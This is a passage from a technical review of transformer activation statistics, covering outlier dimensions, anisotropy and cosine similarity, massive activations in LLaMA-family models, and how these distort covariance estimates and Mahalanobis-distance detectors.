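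The kurtosis values in these papers are not directly comparable. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* computes kurtosis over the overall sizes of coordinates, so the value rises when those sizes differ, even if each coordinate is Gaussian across tokens. *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* does not subtract the mean first, so a Gaussian whose mean equals its standard deviation has a kurtosis of 2.5 instead of 3. Both measures are suitable for their intended purpose of finding values that low-precision arithmetic handles badly, but neither tests whether a Gaussian detector would fit.

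The distinction matters most for methods that use rotations to avoid large values in single coordinates. *From Attention to Activation*, for instance, uses OrthoAdam, which applies Adam's rescaling in randomly rotated axes so that it no longer favours the model's own coordinates. Spreading a large value over many coordinates makes it easier to store with few bits. But rotating the activations doesn't change any Mahalanobis distance, even if the covariance estimate is shrunk towards a multiple of the identity matrix, because rotation leaves that matrix unchanged. Lower kurtosis across coordinates therefore helps a detector based on Mahalanobis distance only if training has also changed the shape of the activation distribution, not just its orientation.

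Nobody appears to have tested Mahalanobis detectors, whitened probes or concept erasure on models trained to have lighter tails. The residual-free model is the most promising candidate, because its excess kurtosis and its negentropy, a broader measure of distance from a Gaussian, are both close to zero. Those values still would not guarantee that uncorrelated coordinates are independent. For example, if $x$ is a standard Gaussian and $y$ equals $x$ or $-x$ on the toss of a fair coin, both are Gaussian and they are uncorrelated, but they always have the same magnitude. A direct test would be to fit the same Mahalanobis detector to the two matched models in the table and count how many ordinary tokens exceed the chi-square threshold in each.

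## Outlier dimensions and cosine similarity in BERT and GPT-2

Researchers often measure the similarity of two words or sentences by the cosine of the angle between their activation vectors. In several well-known transformers, one to three of the 768 coordinates, called outlier dimensions, largely determine this score. Cosine similarity doesn't adjust for the corpus mean or covariance, so it works best when the data are centred on the origin and vary about equally in every direction. Outlier dimensions violate both conditions because their means are far from zero and their variances are unusually large.

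### Splitting a cosine into coordinates

The cosine of two vectors is a sum with one term per coordinate:

$$\cos(u,v) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{u_i v_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

The vectors $u = (1, 2, -1)$ and $v = (-2, 1, 1)$ have a cosine similarity of −1/6, or about −0.17, so they point in mildly opposed directions. If both are given a fourth coordinate of 30, their cosine similarity rises to 899/906, or about 0.992, and they look nearly parallel even though the first three coordinates are unchanged. The fourth coordinate contributes 0.993 to the new value, and the other three together contribute −0.001.

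Timkey and van Schijndel averaged each coordinate's term in the cosine similarity over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from English Wikipedia. They studied four 12-layer models: BERT and RoBERTa, which learn to fill in hidden words; GPT-2, which learns to predict the next word; and XLNet, which learns to predict words in shuffled order. They then removed the coordinate with the largest average term and measured how much of the variance in the original cosines the remaining coordinates explained.

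| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from the largest coordinate | Variance explained without it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.640 | 27.5% | 96.7% |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 81.9% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 4.6% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 56.6% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 12.4% |
| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.884 | 97.3% | 2.8% |

In the older word-embedding models Word2Vec and GloVe, which give each word one fixed vector, no coordinate contributed more than about a tenth of the average cosine similarity.

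The last two columns of the table can give different impressions of how much one coordinate matters. At GPT-2's final layer, one coordinate supplies three quarters of the average cosine, but the others still explain most of the differences between pairs because that coordinate is fairly steady across tokens. At BERT's layer 11, the dominant coordinate also varies, so it determines which tokens look alike. The same problem appears at GPT-2's final layer when the top three coordinates are removed, since the rest explain only 23% of the variance. The published results for removing three and five coordinates are identical to three decimals at every layer of all four transformers, so one set is probably a copy of the other.

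A few dimensions can also dominate Euclidean distance. At layer 9 of GPT-2, distances computed without the three highest-variance coordinates explain 0.2% of the variance in the original distances.

The dominant coordinates respond strongly to full stops and to the first position in the input. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the average cosine similarity is above 0.99 between tokens in first position and 0.62 between tokens elsewhere. The distributions of many of these coordinates therefore have two peaks, one for a particular token or position and one for everything else. XLNet's final layer may show the same pattern. Its dominant coordinate has a mean of 180, while the others have a mean near zero and a standard deviation of 0.77. If the dominant coordinate stayed near 180, the average cosine similarity would be about 0.99. It is actually 0.88, so the coordinate must be much smaller than 180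 or have the opposite sign on some tokens.

### Centring and rescaling

Standardising subtracts each coordinate's mean over the corpus and divides by its standard deviation. If the last coordinate in the four-coordinate example is always close to 30 and the others have mean zero, subtracting the mean brings the cosine back to about −0.17. If the last coordinate instead has mean zero and a standard deviation of 30, subtracting the mean changes nothing. The cosine is then 0.992 when both vectors have +30 and −0.994 when one has +30 and the other −30. Dividing by the standard deviation changes these values to 0 and −0.29, provided the other coordinates have a standard deviation of 1.

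Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether standardising also brings cosine similarities closer to human judgements, using four collections of similarity ratings that cover 4,577 word pairs. They represented each word by its average vector over a few hundred sentences. Standardising improved the match with the human ratings in every layer of every model except BERT's early layers. After standardising, the final layers did about as well as the middle ones or better. The final layers therefore still contain general information about word meaning. Earlier researchers had concluded that these layers lose it, because a few coordinates obscured it in the cosine similarities.

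Subtracting the mean alone was enough in most models, but it failed in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant coordinates have exceptionally high variance. Removing the leading principal components was less reliable than standardising, and it failed in GPT-2's final layer no matter how many components Timkey and van Schijndel removed.

### Disabling outlier dimensions

A model might work just as well without a coordinate that mostly marks full stops and first positions. Kovaleva and colleagues tested this by zeroing the gain and shift of each layer's last normalisation at the outlier dimensions, which holds those coordinates at zero throughout the model. BERT-base has two such dimensions, 308 and 381, so this changes only 48 of its 110 million parameters.

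Disabling two outlier dimensions in BERT raised the loss on predicting hidden words from 2.30 to 4.53, so the probability of the correct word fell to about a ninth of its former value on (geometric) average. Disabling two random dimensions instead gave an average loss of 2.31. In RoBERTa, disabling two outlier dimensions raised the loss from 1.99 to 7.85. Large values at the same coordinate across layers matter more than scattered large values. When Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed the same number of BERT parameters but chose the largest shifts anywhere in the model, with their matching gains, the loss reached only 3.42.

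Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, replicated the effect in five copies of BERT that had been separately fine-tuned, or trained further on a particular task. Removing the outlier dimensions lowered average accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, from 84.5% to 58.4%. Removing random pairs of dimensions had no measurable effect. The model uses the outlier dimensions, but it can learn the task without them. When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled them before fine-tuning, performance on MNLI fell by only 1.4 points.

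These results seem to conflict with another finding of Timkey and van Schijndel, that zeroing the dominant coordinates in the final layer of GPT-2 or XLNet hardly changes the predicted words. Depth explains part of the difference. Kovaleva and colleagues also found that disabling BERT's outliers only in the last layer did little damage, and that the damage grew as they included earlier layers. Later layers can therefore depend heavily on a coordinate that hardly affects the prediction when it is removed only from the last layer. GPT-2 is also less sensitive to the removal of a single dimension. In its 770-million-parameter version, disabling one dimension throughout the model raised the loss from 3.0 to 3.2, but disabling six multiplied perplexity by more than 300.

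Zeroing a coordinate removes the information in its variation and also shifts it away from the average value that later layers were trained with. Replacing the coordinate with its mean would remove only the variation. If most of the damage then disappeared, the model would depend mainly on the coordinate's average value. Standardising vectors for a similarity score avoids this problem because it changes only a copy of the vectors, not those the model uses.

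### Token frequency and attention

Puccetti and colleagues ran BERT on Wikipedia text to find out what the outlier dimensions encode. They correlated the magnitude of each coordinate with the token's frequency in a corpus similar to BERT's training data. The correlation was much higher for the outlier dimensions than for random ones. Without the outlier dimensions, BERT predicted common tokens more often and rare tokens less often.

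Frequency may explain why a coordinate becomes large without explaining everything the model later uses it for. Dimension 381 correlates most strongly with frequency in layers 4 to 6, where disabling it also does the most harm. But dimension 308 correlates with frequency mainly in the early layers, while disabling it raises the word-prediction loss most in the final ones.

Evidence from other kinds of data is mixed too. Puccetti and colleagues found no outlier dimensions in a protein model and a speech model, and suggest that their small vocabularies of 30 to 40 tokens may be why. A Vision Transformer, which reads patches of images, does have outlier dimensions. Disabling two of them lowered its accuracy from 92.5% to 84.9% on a 100-class image task but hardly affected a 10-class one. Image patches have no word frequencies in the usual sense, so either some other imbalance in the data has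 the same effect or frequency is not the only cause. Puccetti and colleagues did not retrain the model with different token frequencies, which would directly test whether frequency causes outlier dimensions.

A rival explanation attributes the outliers to token position rather than token frequency. *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models* (Hämmerl, Fastowski and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which Ziyang Luo and co-workers trained RoBERTa models with and without the vectors that mark each token's position. The model without these vectors had no outliers but predicted text much worse. The two explanations overlap in practice because BERT's input always starts with the same special token, so the token in first position is also very frequent.

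The outlier dimensions also affect attention. In many of BERT's attention heads, nearly every token attends to the same few special tokens or punctuation marks. This pattern appears as vertical stripes in a plot of the attention weights. When Puccetti and colleagues disabled the outlier dimensions, the stripes vanished in the layer they plotted.

### Whether self-attention causes anisotropy

The standard explanation of anisotropy, the high average cosine between unrelated tokens, also involves rare tokens. During training, the loss pushes the vectors of rare and unused tokens in a consistent direction, and all the vectors drift away from the origin together. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, argue that this cannot fully explain anisotropy. If it did, models that read characters or bytes should be much less anisotropic,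 because they have no rare word fragments. But these models also had a high average cosine in at least one layer, and those that both read and predict characters or bytes seemed to have the highest.

Speech models showed the same pattern, with an average cosine of at least 0.2 in every layer of every model tested. Results varied among vision transformers. ViT had low values throughout and MiT was close to isotropic, so both are exceptions to the claim in the paper's title.

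Godey and colleagues propose that training favours sharp attention, which concentrates on a few tokens, and that this moves the mean of the vectors away from zero. Each token $i$ has a query $q_i$ and a key $k_i$, and it weights token $j$ by the softmax over $j$ of the scaled dot products $q_i\cdot k_j$. When Godey and colleagues added the same vector to every input of an untrained layer, longer vectors produced sharper attention. In saved checkpoints of a BERT model, the average query and average key became more closely aligned during training, in either the same or opposite directions, while attention sharpened.

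The alignment of the two averages does less than the paper suggests. Write $q_i = \bar q + \tilde q_i$ and $k_j = \bar k + \tilde k_j$, where the bars are averages over tokens and the tildes are deviations from them. Then

$$q_i\cdot k_j = q_i\cdot\bar k \;+\; \bar q\cdot\tilde k_j \;+\; \tilde q_i\cdot\tilde k_j.$$

The term $q_i\cdot\bar k$ is the same for every token $j that token $i$ could attend to. Adding a constant to all of softmax's inputs doesn't change its output, so this term has no effect, however large it is. The average query does affect attention, through the term $\bar q\cdot\tilde k_j$. This term is the same for every token $i$, so it makes all tokens attend more to the same targets and produces the vertical stripes that Puccetti and colleagues saw. An off-centre average query is therefore a plausible mechanism for attention to special tokens, but it doesn't need to align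 with the average key. Godey and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and doesn't show that sharp attention requires anisotropy.

Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Not Inherent to Transformers*, report that the larger Pythia models have isotropic embedding spaces, and that these models learn to use their final layer normalisation to achieve this. The normalisation's learned shift can cancel a coordinate's mean, and its gain can shrink an oversized coordinate. The result is a counterexample from language modelling to the strong claim that every transformer must be anisotropic. It is compatible with the weaker claim that attention benefits from off-centre vectors inside the model, because the final normalisation comes after the last attention layer.

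### What average cosine measures

Much of the disagreement depends on what "anisotropy" refers to. If $x$ and $y$ are drawn independently from the same set of vectors, their average cosine is exactly

$$E[\cos(x,y)] = \left\|\,E\!\left[\frac{x}{\|x\|}\right]\right\|^2,$$

the squared length of the average unit vector. It therefore measures how far the directions lean to one side, not how evenly the data spread around their mean.

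To test whether a shared drift explains anisotropy, Godey and colleagues also correlated each layer's average cosine with the length of its mean vector. For several models, including two speech models, they found no significant correlation and concluded that drift is not always responsible. But a layer's mean vector can be longer just because all the vectors in that layer are longer. The average cosine depends on the mean taken after each vector is scaled to length 1, so the lack of correlation with the length of the unscaled mean doesn't show that anisotropy can arise without a shared direction.

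The same paper compares transformers with an isotropic Gaussian, which is centred on the origin and has equal variance in every direction. In 768 dimensions, two draws from it have a cosine within about 0.07 of zero 95% of the time, so the comparison rules out this particular Gaussian for nearly all the transformers, but not Gaussians in general. In high dimensions, a Gaussian with mean $\mu$, covariance $\Sigma$ and total variance $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma$ has an average cosine of roughly $\|\mu\|^2/(\|\mu\|^2 + \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma)$, provided the variance isn't concentrated in a few directions. Moving the mean away from the origin can therefore produce any average cosine between 0 and 1.

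A high average cosine also doesn't require a dominant coordinate. Hämmerl and colleagues measured the average cosine between sentence vectors in two multilingual models. In XLM-R, it was 0.99, and one coordinate contributed 0.89 of it. In multilingual BERT, it was 0.61, but no coordinate contributed more than 0.03. Timkey and van Schijndel's conclusion that a few coordinates cause anisotropy holds for the four models they studied, but not for every transformer.

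### Cosine against rank-based similarity

Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, compares notions of anisotropy by how well they predict a practical failure. The study covers 19 encoders (models that turn a sentence into a vector) with 22 million to 7 billion parameters. Some are general language models, and others were trained specifically to produce sentence vectors. Parupudi scored sentence pairs from seven datasets with 19 similarity measures and calculated the rank correlation between each measure's scores and the correct labels.

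Rank correlation is an alternative to cosine similarity that ranks the coordinates within each vector and correlates the two sets of ranks. This limits the influence of any single coordinate. With 768 coordinates, the largest can contribute at most about 0.004 to the correlation, whatever its value. Measures based on absolute differences also limit the influence of large coordinates, though less strictly.

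Parupudi grouped the encoders by the share of total variance in their highest-variance coordinate. The best alternative beat cosine similarity by an average of 0.055 in the nine encoders where this share exceeded 1%, and by an average of 0.001 in the other ten. The table shows six encoders for which the paper gives individual gains.

| Encoder | Average cosine | Largest coordinate's share of variance | Best gain over cosine |
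|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 | 0.996 | 41.1% | 0.148 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.572 | 15.0% | 0.067 |
| ELECTRA-base | 0.907 | 10.1% | 0.060 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.954 | 8.4% | 0.057 |
| SFR-Embedding-Mistral | 0.415 | 0.5% | 0.004 |
| paraphrase-mpnet | 0.051 | 0.4% | −0.001 |

Across all 19 encoders, the gain has a stronger linear correlation with the largest coordinate's share of the variance (0.95) than with the average cosine (0.69). Without GPT-2, an extreme case, the first correlation falls to 0.91. The two measures differ most clearly for the sentence encoder E5-large. Its average cosine of 0.70, higher than Qwen2.5-7B's, indicates strong anisotropy, but its largest coordinate has only 0.2% of the variance, one of the smallest shares in the study. The offset shared by its embeddings hardly changes the order of their cosines, so it hardly affects the rank correlation with the correct labels,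 which depends only on that order.

The average cosines in this study also depend on how Parupudi formed the sentence vectors. Parupudi averaged the token vectors for GPT-2, ELECTRA and RoBERTa, but used the last token's vector for Qwen2.5. Many sentences end in a full stop, and outlier dimensions in older models respond strongly to full stops, so last-token vectors could be similar for reasons unrelated to meaning. Among the encoders that average over tokens, the gain from other measures still rises with the variance share.

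Parupudi then removed the ten leading principal directions from each encoder. In the nine encoders with concentrated variance, cosine's average score rose from 0.324 to 0.417, and the best alternative's advantage over cosine fell by 87%. Removing ten random directions reduced that advantage by only 10%. In the other ten encoders, removing the leading directions lowered cosine's score by 0.014 because those directions contained useful information. Even after the removal, the first group's score remained well below the second group's original 0.602. Concentrated variance therefore accounts for part of the gap between the groups, and training for similarity probably accounts for much of the rest.

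In Parupudi's test, the removal worked for GPT-2, reducing the advantage of other measures from 0.148 to 0.016. Timkey and van Schijndel, however, found that removing principal components did not help in GPT-2's final layer. They compared words and Parupudi compared sentences, which may explain the difference. Parupudi did not test standardising, which had worked best for words, so it is unclear whether rank-based measures would keep any advantage over a standardised cosine.

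### Standardised coordinates can still be non-Gaussian

Standardising changes only the mean and variance of each coordinate. A Gaussian can have any mean and variance, so the success of standardising is little evidence about whether the activations are Gaussian. For example, suppose a two-peaked coordinate is near 50 for the 5% of tokens that are full stops and near 0 for the rest, with unit noise around both values, while 767 other coordinates are independent standard Gaussians. Before standardising, this coordinate gives two full stops a cosine similarity of about 0.77. Afterwards it still has two peaks, at 4.3 for full stops and −0.2 for other tokens, but it contributes only about 0.02 to the cosine similarity of two full stops.

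The correction fixes the similarity score, but the coordinate still has two peaks, and its kurtosis is about 18 both before and after. About one token in 40 has a value of 4.3 or more, compared with about one in 100,000 under a Gaussian with the same mean and variance.

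## Massive activations in LLaMA2-7B and what they do to a covariance matrix

Massive activations are much rarer and much larger than the high values of the two-peaked coordinate in the last example, which occurred on one token in 20. Sun and colleagues, who named them, studied them most closely in LLaMA2-7B, which has 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates per token. In short test sentences, they found at most four such values among the roughly 40,000 numbers in a layer's output. All were at coordinates 1415 and 2533, on the first token in the text and the first full stop or newline.

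In one middle layer of LLaMA2-7B, the four massive activations had magnitudes of 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, compared with a median of 0.2. They appear abruptly in the output of layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30. The largest averaged 2,557 over 100 sequences, with a standard deviation of 141. LLaMA2-13B has similar values at coordinates 2100 and 4743, but only on the first token.

### Setting the values to zero or to their mean

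Sun and colleagues tested whether the model uses these values by changing them only in the layer where they first appear and letting the rest of the computation run as usual. Setting them to zero in LLaMA2-7B raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.47 to a value reported as infinite. Average accuracy on five reasoning and question-answering tests fell from 69.0% to 36.8%, slightly below chance. In LLaMA2-13B, perplexity rose from 4.88 to 5,729, which means the loss per token rose from 1.59 to 8.65. Zeroing the same number of median-sized values did not hurt performance.

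Setting the massive activations to their average values left perplexity at 5.47 in the smaller model and 4.88 in the larger one. Both models' performance therefore depends on the values being present, but not on their small variations between texts. The experiments that zeroed BERT's outlier dimensions lacked this control. Sun and colleagues conclude that massive activations act as biases, which are constants that the model adds regardless of its input.

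*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* repeated both interventions on 17 models. Setting the massive activations to their mean had almost no effect on any of the models, but the effect of setting them to zero varied greatly from model to model.

| Model | Original perplexity | After zeroing |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.88 | 172 |
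| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 |

The paper found no reliable way to predict which models would break, so a huge value alone is not evidence that a model depends on it.

### How an early layer produces them

The feed-forward networks in LLaMA and many other current models multiply two linear functions of their input. For an input vector $h$, the output is

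$$y = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}h)\odot (W_{\text{up}}h)\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and SiLU is a smooth function that damps negative numbers. Because of the multiplication, doubling a large input can quadruple the output.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, show how this produces massive activations in LLaMA2-7B. For the affected tokens, SiLU hardly changes its input, so each output coordinate is approximately a quadratic function of $h$. In the few coordinates that become massive, a single direction $s$ dominates this function, and the output is about $\lambda_k (s\cdot h)^2$, with a very large $\lambda_k$. The direction is nearly the same for all of these coordinates, so a token whose $h$ points along $s$ makes them all massive, in fixed proportions. The magnitudes in LLaMA2-7B fit this account, since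 2,622/1,547 and 802/477 are both about 1.7. Residual addition then carries the values through the middle layers, until the feed-forward network of layer 31 cancels them by adding similar values with the opposite sign.

The first token can attend only to itself, so each attention layer applies the same linear map to it in every text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that this map turns almost any first token towards $s$. In seven Llama and Qwen models, more than 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first. Full stops and newlines attend mostly to themselves in the early layers, which has a similar effect.

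Only a few weights are responsible for the massive activations. In *House of Cards*, Oh, Shin and Oh (2024) selected the five rows of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ that produce the largest intermediate values in layer 2 of Llama-3-8B. These rows hold about 0.0005% of the model's parameters. Zeroing them raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.75 to 104.6 and lowered average accuracy on five tests from 73.0% to 39.4%. Zeroing all the other rows in both matrices instead removed thousands of times as many weights but did much less damage, with a perplexity of 10.2 and an accuracy of 71.0%.

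Mao, Chen and colleagues (October 2026) challenged part of the quadratic account in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*. In the six models they tested, SiLU left its input roughly unchanged only in LLaMA2-7B. They propose instead that a single coordinate of the feed-forward network's input triggers the massive activations. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, this is coordinate 894. On the first token of one example, its value is 8.8, while every other coordinate is below 2 in magnitude. In LLaMA2-7B, it is coordinate 310, which is not one of the two coordinates that become massive.

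Mao and colleagues fed random vectors to the feed-forward network of LLaMA-3.2-1B. Massive activations appeared in the output when they moved the largest entry to coordinate 894, but not when they moved it to coordinate 0 or 1742. They also prove that, as the value $x$ of one input coordinate grows, the output approaches $x^2$ times a fixed vector. For the trigger coordinate, a few entries account for nearly all of that vector's length. The two accounts would largely agree if $s$ pointed almost exactly along one coordinate axis.

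In another experiment, they overwrote the trigger coordinate's value on the first token and measured the share of attention that token received in the next layer. The share stayed near 0.89 for every value from 25 down to −2.5, and fell to about 0.46 only below −7.5. Other tokens have values around −1 to 1 at this coordinate without becoming massive. These results suggest that something else in the first token's vector keeps attracting attention when the trigger value is small.

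Mao and colleagues don't explain why the massive values end up in one coordinate during training. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) follows these values through training and attributes their alignment with single coordinates to the optimizer, not the architecture. Elhage and colleagues suspected the same of large coordinates in general.

### Attention to the tokens that carry them

From layer 3 of LLaMA2-7B onwards, most attention goes to the two tokens with massive activations. The normalisation before attention, which divides each vector by its root mean square, helps to explain why. The first token's two large values average 2,557 and −1,507, giving its vector a root mean square of about 46. Dividing by 46 turns them into 55 and −32, and a typical value of 0.2 into 0.004. So the attention layer receives almost the same vector whatever the first token was, and computes almost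 the same key and value from it.

Attention weights must sum to 1, even in a head that has nothing useful to add. Sun and colleagues found that the two tokens contribute nearly the same vector to the attention output at every later position, so attending to them amounts to adding a constant. When they trained GPT-2 with an extra learned key and value in each head to supply this constant, massive activations no longer appeared. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* reports that the same change did not remove them from a one-billion-parameter LLaMA model.

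It is less clear whether massive activations cause this concentration of attention in general. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that massive activations appear two layers before it in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia and at the same depth in Llama, which is compatible with causation. But when Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a different normalisation, its largest activation was 153 instead of 3,818, and attention to the first token was stronger. A model can therefore learn the same attention pattern without values in the thousands. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) lists compressing middle-layer representations among the other functions researchers have proposed for massive activations.

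### Which current models have them

For *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026), Chen, Tian and colleagues ran 5,000 texts through 24 checkpoints from eight model families: Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3, Qwen3.5, Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Ling and gpt-oss. The table shows the largest activation in the layer they examined and its ratio to the median for the same token.

| Model | Largest value | Ratio to median |
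|---|---:|---:|
| Gemma-3-27B | 696,320 | 22,300 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 43,008 | 7,200 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35,328 | 2,800 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13,248 | 2,600 |
| Ling-mini | 10,240 | 7,800 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1,512 | 2,600 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 956 | 280 |

Chen and colleagues count 20 of the 24 models as having massive activations by the 2024 criterion, which requires a ratio of 1,000. By the values they list, two of those 20 don't meet it. The ratio is 59 for Gemma-2-2B and 742 for Qwen3.5-27B. The other three Qwen3.5 models fail even by their count, so this family is the main exception. Model size alone doesn't reliably predict the peak activation. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks, peaks at less than a twentieth of the value in Qwen3-32B.

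Other researchers have found massive activations in Llama 3, Phi-4, Ministral 3 and a Llama model that DeepSeek retrained, but not in OLMo-2-7B. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) covers models that replace some of their attention layers with linear attention, which takes less compute. In these models, the token with the largest value changes more often from one layer to the next. All of the models above have public weights. Outsiders can't test closed models, because the test requires internal activations.

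### A covariance matrix with one extreme token in 2,048

The effect on a covariance matrix is easiest to see in artificial data. Take 4,096 coordinates that are independent standard Gaussians, with one exception. On the first token of each 2,048-token sequence, the first coordinate equals 1,000. With $p = 1/2{,}048$, its mean is 0.49 and its variance is

$$\sigma^2 = p(1-p)\cdot 1{,}000^2 + (1-p)\cdot 1 \approx 489.$$

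The coordinate's standard deviation is therefore about 22, although it would be 1 without the one token in 2,048 that has the massive activation. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) counts massive activations among the high-variance coordinates of the residual stream. In this example, a single token per sequence contributes 99.8% of the coordinate's variance.

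Whitening divides the coordinate by 22, although its standard deviation on ordinary tokens is only 1. Suppose an anomalous input raises the coordinate to 10 on an ordinary token. This would add 100 to the squared Mahalanobis distance if the covariance matrix were fitted only to ordinary tokens, but it adds about 0.2 when the matrix is fitted to all tokens. The detector therefore barely responds to such changes in this coordinate.

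The squared distance averages 4,096 across tokens, and the extreme activation adds $999.5^2/489 \approx 2{,}040$ to its own token's distance. The total of about 6,140 is far above the chi-square threshold of 4,310, which only 1% of Gaussian tokens would exceed. A detector using that threshold would flag the first token of every sequence.

Making the extreme value larger hardly changes this result, because it raises the variance in the same proportion. The addition cannot exceed $(1-p)/p = 2{,}047$, whether the value is 1,000 or Gemma's 696,320. Two coordinates that become massive together, in fixed proportions, share this limit, but they look almost perfectly correlated. If LLaMA2-7B's two coordinates took their average extreme values on one token in 2,048 and were otherwise independent with unit variance, their correlation would be about −0.999.

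The limit applies only if the fit includes the extreme tokens. If a researcher fits the matrix without first tokens but then scores complete texts, the coordinate's variance is 1 and each first token adds $1{,}000^2$, or a million. This mismatch is easy to create by accident, for example by using different preprocessing code for the training and test texts.

Normalising each token first changes the distances again, since RMSNorm without its learned gain limits every value to $\sqrt{4{,}096} = 64$. The extreme value becomes 63.9, and the other coordinates of that token shrink to about a sixteenth of their size. If the covariance matrix includes these tokens, their squared distance is about 1,380, much lower than for an ordinary token, so the most unusual vector in the data appears to be the most typical. A low score on that token is therefore no evidence that the input is normal, because it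 can hide a real anomaly.

### How many tokens a variance estimate needs

Heavy tails also make the covariance matrix harder to estimate. If $s^2$ is the variance of $n$ independent tokens drawn from a distribution with variance $\sigma^2$ and kurtosis $\kappa$, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(s^2) \approx \frac{\sigma^4(\kappa - 1)}{n}.$$

The standard error relative to the true variance is therefore $\sqrt{(\kappa-1)/n}$. A Gaussian has $\kappa = 3$, so 200 tokens give a standard error of 10%. The number of tokens needed for the same accuracy is proportional to $\kappa - 1$.

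| Coordinate | Kurtosis | Tokens for a 10% standard error |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gaussian | 3 | 200 |
| Logistic | 4.2 | 320 |
| Gaussian with ten times the scale on 1% of tokens | 76 | 7,500 |
| Equal to 1,000 on one token in 2,048 | 2,038 | 204,000 |

The last row requires about a thousand times as many tokens as the first. Almost all of the variance comes from the extreme tokens, and 204,000 tokens contain only about 100 of them. A random sample of 1,000 tokens has a 61% chance of containing no extreme token, in which case the estimated variance is about 1. With one extreme token, the estimate is about 1,000. No sample of this size can give an estimate near the true value of 489. For a t-distribution with infinite kurtosis, the formula gives no finite sample size.

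The formula assumes that tokens are independent, which isn't true if a researcher collects whole sequences. Each sequence then contains exactly one first token, so the share of extreme tokens doesn't fluctuate and the estimate is much more stable. But the estimate depends on sequence length. In the constructed example, the coordinate's standard deviation is 88 with sequences of 128 tokens, 22 with 2,048 and 11 with 8,192. Two researchers can therefore get very different covariance matrices for the same model because they cut their texts into pieces of different lengths.

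### Which tokens a method reads

A method that reads only the last token usually avoids the problem in models whose massive activations are limited to the first token, such as GPT-2 and LLaMA2-13B. It is less safe in LLaMA2-7B, because the full stop that ends a single-sentence prompt is also the first one in the text, and so carries massive activations. Without the full stop, the sentence's last token doesn't have them. A detector or probe could easily pick up this difference in punctuation instead of the property of interest. In Mistral-7B, Phi-2 and LLaMA2-70B, massive activations can also occur on other delimiters and on words such as "and" or "of".

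Averaging over all tokens makes the extreme value smaller but makes it depend on the length of the text. In the constructed example, the first token contributes 50 to the average of a 20-token text and 5 to that of a 200-token text, while the ordinary variation in these averages is only about 0.22 and 0.07. The coordinate therefore mostly measures text length. If a researcher fitted a detector to texts of exactly 200 tokens and gave it one of 20, this coordinate alone would add about 400,000 to the squared distance.

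Massive activations most affect methods that read every token. If a detector reports the highest token score in a text, that score will usually come from the first token. Averaging the scores reduces this effect in long texts, but in a 20-token text, adding a million to one token's score still raises the average by 50,000.

The start of the text also needs to be the same in every sample. Many models expect a special start-of-text token, which some software adds automatically. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* found massive activations in Gemma-7B and two Gemma 2 models only when this token was present. Oh and colleagues report that massive activations in Mistral-7B move from the first full stop to the start token when it is added. Further training can also change where they occur. In Mixtral-8x7B, they disappeared from newlines after training to follow instructions, so a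 covariance matrix from the original model may not suit the chat version.

### Dropping, clipping and robust estimates

Researchers can correct for extreme tokens in a copy of the activations, without altering the model. The table compares the ways to do this for the constructed example. The right-hand column is for an ordinary token where the coordinate rises to 10.

| Treatment | Extreme token adds | Ordinary token at 10 adds |
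|---|---:|---:|
| Keep every token | 2,040 | 0.2 |
| Drop extreme tokens from the fit only | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| Drop them from the fit and from scoring | Not scored | 100 |
| Clip the coordinate to between −10 and 10 | 95 | 95 |
| Use a robust covariance estimate | About 1,000,000 | About 100 |

Dropping special tokens is the simplest remedy and works well if their positions are known. Removing the first token is enough for GPT-2, but not for every model. In Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Falcon-7B, massive activations also occur on ordinary words such as "polished" and "cold". A safer rule is to find the few affected coordinates and drop any token whose activation there exceeds a limit. But the detector then ignores massive activations in unexpected places, which might be a sign of unusual processing.

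Clipping keeps every token in the analysis and limits the damage even if the training and test texts differ. But it makes the extreme token indistinguishable from an ordinary token with a value of 10 in this coordinate. Each coordinate also needs its own limits, set relative to its median and usual spread, because a fixed limit of 10 would erase nearly all the variation in an outlier dimension that always stays near 30.

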